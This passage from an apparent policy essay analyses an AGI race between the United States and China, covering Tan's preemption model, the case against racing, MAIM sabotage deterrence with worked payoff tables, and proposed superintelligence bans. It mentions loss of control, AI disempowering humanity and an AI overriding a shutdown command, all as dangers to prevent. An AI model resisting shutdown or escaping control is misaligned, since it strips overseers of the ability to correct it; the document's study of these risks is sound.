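Tan's remedy is to change the payoffs. He first calculates when deploying AGI would be best for both players together. A planner acting for both would count the catastrophe twice, since each player would suffer it. If the odds of catastrophe were even, the planner would wait until AGI was worth 42. A player that ignored its rival and waited until it expected a gain would deploy at 22, which is still too early, because it would count only its own loss.

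A cost that falls only on the leader can raise the preemption threshold. Tan proposes requiring whoever wants to deploy AGI to first put up a large deposit, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. The follower wouldn't have to pay, so this cost doesn't cancel. If the leader loses the deposit whenever its AGI is misaligned, a deposit of 10 raises the preemption threshold in the example from 2 to 12, and a deposit of twice D, or 40, raises it to 42.

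Because nobody could collect the deposit after an extinction, Tan wants the leader to lose it for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. This is stricter than his formula, which charges the leader only if the AGI is misaligned. If an uncertified leader were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 20 would be enough at even odds.

He concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and he expects the method to work best for disasters that people would survive. A front-runner might also willingly give up its deposit to dominate everyone else. A more basic problem is that his proposal needs a regulator. The American government could require deposits from American companies, which would help with the race among them, but nobody can require one from the American or Chinese government.

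The other way is to give the follower a share of the prize. If both players got half, neither would gain by going first. The share has to be close to half to make much difference. In the example with even odds, giving the follower a quarter raises the preemption threshold only from 2 to 4, and raising it to 42 requires giving the follower 47.6 per cent. Tan suggests a treaty based on the "windfall clause", under which whoever profits enormously from AI would distribute part of the gains.

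It is unclear who could enforce a treaty that requires the winner to share. Tan expects the first AGI to give its owner complete dominance, and a state with that much power could refuse. A promise to share would be more believable if AGI made its owner rich without making it invincible, but then the race would also be less desperate.

Tan thinks a treaty to share the gains should be paired with monitoring. If each side can see that the other is years from AGI, neither needs to hurry. But near the end of the race, monitoring could make things worse, because a state that saw its rival about to win might deploy its own unsafe system first. It would have less reason to do so if it were assured a large share of the gains.

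### Whether a second project adds risk

The cancellation also depends on the assumption in Tan's model that a player that stays out of the race has no effect on the probability of catastrophe. In the model, only the first AGI matters, and it is equally dangerous whether one state or two tried to build it. If a second project adds risk, staying out lowers the probability of catastrophe even when the rival is certain to build.

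We can calculate how much it would have to add. Keep the earlier payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for extinction, so that losing is as bad as winning is good and doom is nine times worse. If the rival builds alone at a risk of 50 per cent, the government that refrains gets

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−90) = −50

If the government builds too, it is as likely to win as to lose. The payoffs from winning and losing cancel out, so its expected payoff is −90 times the total risk.

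| Total risk if both build | Building | Refraining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −45 | −50 | Build |
| 55% | −49.5 | −50 | Build |
| 60% | −54 | −50 | Refrain |

More generally, let p be the risk if only the rival builds. Refraining is better if the second project adds more than

(1 − p) × 10 / 90

In other words, the government should stay out if joining would destroy more than a ninth of humanity's remaining chance of survival.

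| Risk if only the rival builds | Added risk that makes refraining better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 points |
| 20% | 8.9 points |
| 50% | 5.6 points |
| 95% | 0.6 points |

The higher the extinction risk from a rival's project, the less risk a second project has to add before refraining is the better choice. A state joins the race to avoid being dominated by a rival that survives. If the rival's AGI will almost certainly kill everyone, including the rival, the state has little chance of being dominated, and even a small extra risk of extinction from its own project outweighs that chance.

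Whether a second project adds risk depends on what happens after the first one succeeds. If both states eventually deployed AGI, and each system had an independent 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 75 per cent. On these payoffs, refraining would then be better whenever each system's risk was above about 11 per cent. But if the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building another, only one system would ever pose a risk. Roussel and colleagues assume this in their model, though they acknowledge that the losing state might still build its own.

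Even if only the first system matters, a second competitor can make that system more dangerous by causing its builder to hurry. But competition could also lower the risk. If the rival's system carries a 50 per cent risk, the government's carries 30 per cent, and each is equally likely to come first, the total risk falls from 50 per cent to 40 per cent. This is the best version of the safer builder's argument, and it works only if that builder remains safer while racing.

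The calculation also depends on how bad losing would be. If the government considered losing no worse than a world without AGI, an added risk of 2.6 percentage points would be enough to make it refrain at even odds. If it considered losing as bad as extinction, it would build no matter how much risk that added, unless extinction were certain. Some governments might well see losing this way. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Someone who repeats such a slogan may be thinking of their own death or a war that many people survive. The slogan is harder to defend when the alternative to foreign rule is human extinction.

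In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing while a rival races can be the better choice because the state that pauses can still win safely. In Tan's, the follower has already lost, so its caution can't help anyone. The difference is greatest for a state with a large lead. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state that would win 88 per cent of the time in an all-out race would still win 62 per cent of the time if it alone paused, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 15 to about 6 per cent. If only the trailing state paused, the risk would fall to just 14.6 per cent. A leader that gave up AGI for good would have no chance of winning with a safe system, so this argument supports using a lead to be careful more than abandoning the project.

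### The case for racing

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, thought China could still win, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead, unlike one barely ahead, could give up some of it to work on alignment while AI was rapidly improving itself, when he thought extra time would be most useful. He thought a lead would also let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

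Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI when its competitors don't will have a decisive advantage.
3. Every other country's security depends on which state that is.
4. Some rival is already racing or is likely to start.

They accept all four for much of their argument and still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

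One of their reasons is that racing makes it hard to use a lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner wants to. Much safety research consists of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. These tests are useful only if somebody will hold a system back when it fails, and a government in a race is under pressure not to. Racing also leaves less time for research at every stage. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems and use them as assistants before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing argue, as Bostrom does, that researchers need advanced systems to study, but that is a reason to spend a long time with each one, which a racing state can't do.

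Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would use a lead in the way Aschenbrenner hoped. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. His plan also requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then to accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable losses. The lead would have to be long enough for years of alignment research, and a lead of a few months, like those between American companies, would be too short.

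Even perfect alignment would leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list war and the abuse of power by whoever controls the AGI, both of which *The Manhattan Trap* also describes. They add that societies could collapse if they don't have time to recover from one rapid change before the next, and that competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their own institutions.

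Reducing these dangers depends partly on laws, treaties and public debate. AI could help with some of this, but there is a limit to how fast legislatures and rival governments can act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count anything at least as bad as 100 million deaths as a catastrophe, so not all of these dangers add much to the risk of extinction. But they make winning the race less attractive, and they could arise long after the first AGI is built.

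Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country whose AI scores 30 on some scale of ability might dominate one whose AI scores 15, but perhaps not one whose AI scores 29. It would be hard to gain a large lead, because rivals could steal the leading system. Security experts grade AI companies from one to five, and only a company at level five could keep out a determined and well-funded state. In 2025 the companies were generally thought to be at level two or three.

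If a rival can easily steal AI research, a government that races is also doing research for its rival. Refraining would leave the rival less to copy, which makes it more likely that restraint would delay the rival's AGI. Restraint wouldn't do much to delay a rival that could reach AGI through its own research.

If AGI may bring no decisive advantage, losing the race should also be less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum seem to overlook this when they summarize their argument as a game. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, then change the payoffs to reflect the dangers of racing, the doubts about a decisive advantage, and the benefits of cooperation. The result is a stag hunt in which each state gets 5 if both refrain and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 3, and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning may not bring dominance,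 but they leave the loser's payoff at 0. If losing is less bad too, that payoff should rise, and if it rose above 1, a state would do best to refrain even if its rival raced.

They mention a second reason why their payoffs may favor racing too much. Human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which the game leaves out. If the danger of extinction made a race between two states worth −1 instead of 1, refraining would again be best whatever the rival did. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs more than the exact numbers, but this change would alter the order.

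### Whether racing makes the rival race

Given these payoffs, a state should still race if it is sure that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do in that case. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state can influence what its rival does. Racing gives the rival a reason to fear falling behind and to conclude that mutual restraint is impossible, while refraining makes the rival less likely to race.

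This influence could matter more than the government's own project. In the example at the start of this section, restraint reduced the risk only from 50 to 40 per cent because the rival still had an 80 per cent chance of building. If American restraint lowered that chance to 50 per cent, the risk would fall to 25 per cent. But restraint could also encourage a rival that is behind, which might see a chance to overtake a leader that had slowed down. If the rival became certain to build, the risk would return to 50 per cent, and the government would have given up its chance of winning.

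In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think the United States and China were in a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. These are fair signs that neither government was treating AGI as a matter of national survival, but they are weak evidence about the companies. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues added that the US government had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing China to buy Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do this if it were convinced that the race would decide its survival.

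Their judgment that China does not appear to be racing is weaker evidence because it rests on public behavior, and a state racing in secret would have good reason to look uninterested. They also note that much of the American talk of a race comes from the technology industry, which benefits from policies that help it compete. That is a reason to check the industry's claims about China, though they may still be true.

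### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into three kinds: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The danger of being overtaken is easy to forget when people describe racing as the way to avoid defeat. At most one state can win, and a state that races and loses will have pushed its rival to go faster.

Two states could go to war because each believes it would win, since nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles and tests of what AI can do are often inaccurate. Cyberattacks could add to the confusion if one side entered a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to decide, which might tempt a weaker state to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent. Taiwan, where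 China and the United States could already come into conflict, also supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would deliberately start a war to stop its rival from building superintelligence. Officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would see no need for such a war, and attacking a nuclear power over data centers would be an extraordinary gamble. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it had clear evidence that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, is more skeptical that AI could disarm a nuclear power, because the defender could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Still, a state might act on a mistaken fear of being disarmed.

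Loss of control is the danger that most clearly separates an AGI race from earlier arms races. A state that builds more missiles than its rival doesn't usually have to worry that the missiles will take over. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it diverts money and time from safety research and makes the two leading countries less willing to share what they learn. It also encourages secrecy, which would give the public less chance to object.

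These are good reasons not to start a race, and they also apply to a race that has already begun, because each side can still make it faster and more dangerous. They are weaker reasons for a government whose rival is certain to build AGI whatever anyone else does. Suppose such a government estimates a 95 per cent risk of extinction from the rival's project. Refraining is worth −86 on the earlier payoffs. Joining is worth −85.5 if it adds no risk, and −90 if it makes extinction certain. The government can gain at most half a point by building and could lose up to four, so the case for joining is weak. But if it could stop the rival without a war, so that nobody built AGI, it would gain 86 points.

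## Deterring a rival by threatening to disable its project

A government that expects a rival's AGI to kill everyone could try to stop the rival instead of racing it or standing aside. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that each great power threaten to disable any rival's project to build superintelligence first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

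### How the threat would work

A state has reason to fear that a rival could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and get everyone killed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) conclude in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no great power would wait to find out which would happen. A threatened state would probably start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. Each step up this "escalation ladder" would give the rival another chance to stop its project.

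*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. To make this less dangerous, it recommends that states tell each other what would provoke an attack, allow inspections, and build unfortified data centers far from cities.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats threats of sabotage as a possible default. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states attack projects they fear. But North Korea has nuclear weapons today, and China and the United States could answer sabotage with a nuclear attack on the attacker's cities, which none of the three targets could have done.

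David Abecassis sets out what such a threat needs to work in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives his own views and not the institute's. The state making the threat must be able to detect the forbidden activity and carry out the attack, and the rival must believe that the state would attack. The rival must also have no way to reach superintelligence without the forbidden activity, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

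Hendrycks suggests forbidding an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human researchers. He and Khoja reject AGI as the line because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to avoid. A state could therefore respect MAIM and still build AGI, as long as it did not let the AGI design its own successors. Someone who thinks AGI itself could kill everyone would need the line drawn before AGI is built.

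### What the estimate of extinction changes

Whether a state would carry out its threat depends partly on how likely it thinks the rival's AGI is to kill everyone. Suppose the rival will build AGI unless somebody stops it. As before, living under the rival's AGI is worth −10, extinction −90, and a world without AGI 0. The government is considering a physical attack that has a 30 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. It values such a war at −45 and assumes that the war would end the rival's project. If there is no war, the attack has an even chance of ending the project for good.

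The attack therefore has a 30 per cent chance of leading to war, a 35 per cent chance of stopping the rival peacefully and a 35 per cent chance of failing. If the rival's AGI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, doing nothing is worth

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−90) = −18

and attacking is worth

0.3 × (−45) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.35 × (−18) = −19.8

| Extinction risk from the rival's AGI | Extinction risk the attack removes | Doing nothing | Attacking |
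|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 61.8 points | −86 | −43.6 |
| 50% | 32.5 points | −50 | −31 |
| 10% | 6.5 points | −18 | −19.8 |
| 1% | 0.7 points | −10.8 | −17.3 |

Attacking a rival's project becomes worthwhile when the risk of extinction from AGI reaches about 13 per cent. At 95 per cent, the government should attack even if war were certain, so its threat is credible. At 10 per cent, it would be accepting a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war to reduce the risk of extinction by 6.5 percentage points, and a rival that knew this could ignore the threat.

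Some kinds of sabotage can be justified even on a low estimate of extinction risk. If a covert operation had only a 5 per cent chance of starting a war and otherwise worked equally well, the government should attempt it to avoid being dominated, even if the rival's AGI carried no risk of extinction. A government that thought domination was half as bad as extinction would make the physical attack for the same reason. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the fear of domination as well as the fear of extinction, so their prediction could come true even between governments that don't believe AGI could cause extinction.

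The example assumes that a successful attack ends the project. An attack that only delayed the rival would lower the risk of extinction only to the extent that somebody used the time to make AGI safer or to reach an agreement. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the debate and makes the choice depend on similar judgments. If researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment without a long pause, forcing one might justify some risk of war. But avoiding escalation should come first if a nuclear war would be bad enough and sabotage likely enough to start one.

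### Whether the rival would back down

A rival needs deterring only if it expects to gain by building. If winning is worth 10 to it, that means it puts the risk of extinction below 10 per cent. For a rival that puts the risk at 5 per cent, building is worth 5 if nobody interferes and about −12 if the government attacks. That rival should hold back if it thinks an attack is more than 30 per cent likely.

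Almost all of the deterrent effect comes from the danger of war. If the attack could never start a war and still had an even chance of ending the project, trying to build would be worth 2.5 to the rival and giving up would be worth 0, so the rival would try even if it were sure of being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja report a general form of this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, who argue that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged.

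Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. A determined rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That may be true, but a slower rival can still reach superintelligence. MAIM seems to face a dilemma. An attack with little risk of war is easy to carry out but gives the rival little reason to stop. An attack that could start a war is frightening, but it is hard to threaten credibly unless the government making the threat thinks extinction is likely or greatly fears domination.

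Delaney estimates how likely the whole sequence is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state making the threat. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down:

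0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one analyst's judgments, and even a lengthy delay might not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

### Deterring others while building

A state that threatens its rival while building AGI itself gives the rival less reason to stop. In the example, holding back was worth 0 to the rival because nobody else was building. If the state making the threat is also building, a rival that holds back will have to live with that state's AGI, which at a 5 per cent risk is worth −14 to the rival. Suppose the two states are equally likely to win a race and a war would end both projects. The rival should then hold back only if it thinks an attack is more than 61 per cent likely, compared with 30 per cent when nobody else was building.

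The threat would also be harder to justify. If the United States or China attacked a foreign project because AGI might kill everyone, while letting its own companies use the same methods, other countries would reasonably conclude that it wanted a monopoly. The rival could also cite the risk of extinction to justify attacking first.

Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke the United States to escalate. But he thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage, it would also be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. That willingness would make the threat much more effective, because the United States would know that stopping would not leave it at China's mercy.

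A government could, in some circumstances, consistently build AGI while threatening to disable a rival's project. It could follow the same limits it enforces on others, such as a ban on intelligence recursion. Or it could believe that its own project was much safer, but then it would need to convince a rival who probably believes the opposite. A government that objects to anyone building AGI with present methods has neither option and would have to stop its own companies before threatening a rival.

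### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could not watch each other well enough for this kind of deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than comparable American models. Work on superintelligence may also be spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond. Spying is risky too, because agents who monitor a project could also steal its secrets, so the other side would have reason to suspect that monitoring was an excuse for racing ahead.

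A state might miss a real project and end up dominated, or it might attack a harmless one. Arnold imagines American officials discovering that China is stockpiling advanced chips and mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if intelligence analysts were usually right. Suppose that one in twenty suspicious projects is really an attempt to build superintelligence, and that analysts judge 90% of projects of either kind correctly. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 95. If a state attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

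Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes inspections. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks it could happen faster. He also finds the argument about inspections circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack to obtain inspections, but would need to know that the project was dangerous before it could make the threat. Espionage could provide the first evidence, but a government would then be risking war on whatever evidence its spies had found.

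Even with perfect information, it is difficult to decide how much progress by a rival would justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives "salami slicing" as the main example, in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. AI already does some of the work of AI research, and its share could grow without the research becoming autonomous on any particular day.

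Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. States could also clarify their limits through talks or a minor act of sabotage that served as a warning. The comparison is imperfect because AI progress may be less sudden and less visible than the collapse of a power grid.

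Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Other states could detect these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But countries would lose some of the benefits of ordinary AI. That loss would be small next to a 50 per cent chance of extinction, but harder to accept if the chance were 1 per cent. A state that enforced such a line would be using sabotage to keep anyone from getting near AGI, which goes well beyond what Hendrycks and his co-authors propose.

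### Dispersed computing and the danger of war

An attacker might not be able to stop a project even after finding it. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centers, train models at several sites at once or move the work underground. Abecassis adds that developers whose training run was sabotaged could resume from an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, China and the United States sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going, only more slowly.

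RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects are currently easy to attack. These projects need enormous data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and they depend on fragile supply chains for chips. Protecting the data centers and supply chains would take considerable time and effort, which would make a project less competitive. This is a good answer while training remains concentrated in a few places, but a state that took the threat seriously would have strong reason to disperse it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

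Missile attacks could easily start a war, and even cyberattacks might. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Fear of such retaliation could deter a state from sabotage. Mazarr fears that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

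Hendrycks and Khoja consider escalation unavoidable if rational states race to superintelligence without cooperating. They regard the attempt at dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defense. Escalating through agreed steps would at least be safer than a sudden attack by a frightened government. Mazarr rejects the premise because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one state could suddenly dominate the rest. If he is right, threatening to attack data centers would create a danger of war that might not otherwise exist.

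He would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over limiting the pace of progress. Fortified data centers would make sabotage less tempting, but they would also protect a project that was about to kill everyone. So the choice between vulnerability and resilience depends on whether a government is more afraid of war or of what its rival is building.

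### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor model

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AGI. A state that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed in return, so neither side could win. But the first state to get AGI might win permanently, so each would launch an unsafe system to keep the other from launching first. This is the same situation as Tan's "suicide region", and the argument has the same limit because it assumes that the rival will go ahead, which sabotage is meant to prevent.

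Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. A state using MAIM therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, or even to let its rival know who carried out the sabotage. They also observe that nuclear deterrence has lasted despite never fully meeting the conditions theorists set for it.

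But this difference also makes MAIM less stable. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to strike back, so neither gained by attacking first and both could safely wait. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to act, because a rival that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. This would give the rival a reason to rush the final stage of development, when haste is most likely to lead to loss of control.

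### Sabotage as a trap

Root's RAND paper of June 2026 begins with the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which the United States and China are trapped into sabotaging each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope instead that the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. The two could be compatible, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But Root's result is another reason for caution, since it shows what might happen if threats fail.

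He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated choices and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each worsens competition and instability. The result for repeated choices contrasts with Abraham and colleagues' model, where the prospect of future punishment can sustain a slowdown if AGI is far enough away.

In his last version, the dangers of misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI accumulate, which could create the conditions for the two countries to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI from spreading. A small risk can become large if states keep taking it. If, for illustration, each year of mutual sabotage and racing carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance over twenty years would be about 33 per cent. Two governments that would tolerate the annual risk might not tolerate the cumulative one. But both would have to recognize the danger in time, and each would have to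 believe that the other did too.

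## Options other than building and deterring

A government that thinks AGI is too dangerous to build could try to get every other government to refrain too. If that failed, it could try to get whoever builds AGI to go more slowly or build something less dangerous. Campaigners and AI companies have proposed plans of both kinds, and in September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States put forward bills. Most of these plans are meant to prevent superintelligence, so how much they would restrict AGI depends on their definitions.

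### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, points out that the signatories range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

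The public seems to agree with them. Roussel and colleagues cite the institute's polling as showing that 64 per cent of Americans want nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this. But a ban that stays in place until researchers agree on the risk could last a very long time, because their estimates are so far apart.

MIRI has drafted the text of an international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. It would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice,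 so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit:

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take a long time to break the rule. The drafters admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and investors, and creating some danger of authoritarian abuse, but they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

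Two groups of legislators want to start with a ban at home. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced theirs on 3 September 2026 in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and the bill would ban any AI that meets either. The first covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the bill would probably ban AGI as well. A court might even apply it to models already on sale, which do as well as people at many tasks.

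Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as overriding a shutdown command. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence in other countries.

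Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill five days later. Miotti's nonprofit, ControlAI, wrote it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI that could seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

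Nobody could safely test for this by letting an AI try, so the draft also covers what might lead to it. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. The draft would also ban AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves.

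Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked toward superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. Good intentions would be no defense, and the ban would also apply to the government. If a developer's work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Better general-purpose models tend to be better at hacking and persuasion, so the draft could stop much of the work on them in Britain, even on models far below superintelligence.

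A British ban alone would do little about a danger that comes mostly from other countries. The draft doesn't apply to work done wholly abroad, so a company could move its research. But it would require the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year.

To work, a ban has to cover nearly everyone who could build AGI. In the earlier example of five contenders, each with a 30 per cent chance of building AGI, a ban that stopped three would still leave a 51 per cent chance that somebody succeeded, and one that stopped four would leave a 30 per cent chance.

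As of December 2026, neither bill looks likely to become law soon. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers are exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

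Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the US House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted for the Sanders–Casar bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto from Trump. Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to pass measures that already have support in both parties, such as stronger export controls and perhaps protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

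### The case against a ban

Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that if the United States stopped alone, doing so would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute's main example, as they describe it, is a plan to reach superintelligence that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced in September 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment.

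The warning about China is an argument against one country stopping alone. It doesn't apply to MIRI's agreement, which China would help lead, but it does apply to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose summary doesn't make the American ban depend on what China does. Congress could delay the ban until China adopted one, but American companies would keep building in the meantime. Wu's plan shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government would refuse a treaty.

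Even if every country joined a ban, the world would lose some innovation. If a world with safe AGI is worth 100 and a world without it 90, as assumed earlier, a permanent ban is 9 points worse than building AGI when the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and 40 points better when the risk is 50 per cent.

Critics also fear the power a ban would give governments. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could send inspectors into business premises to test a company's models and bar the company from watching. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no law, and renew the order indefinitely. The draft includes some safeguards: inspectors could not enter private homes, the government could use what it learned only to enforce the act, and each renewal would require a statement to Parliament. A minister could still use these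 powers against a company that had offended the government.

Miotti says an international ban would not need a global regulator. He proposes a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it. A country outside the coalition might see little difference between this and a global regulator. But *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a superintelligence under human control would give a few people enormous power over everyone else. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has to compare the powers needed to enforce a ban with the power superintelligence would give those who control it.

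### What inspectors could check

Two states that agree not to build AGI will each want evidence that the other is complying. Inspectors can most easily check things that are large and expensive. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so a register could record each chip's path from the factory to its owner.

| What a state might hide | How others could find it | Why they might miss it |
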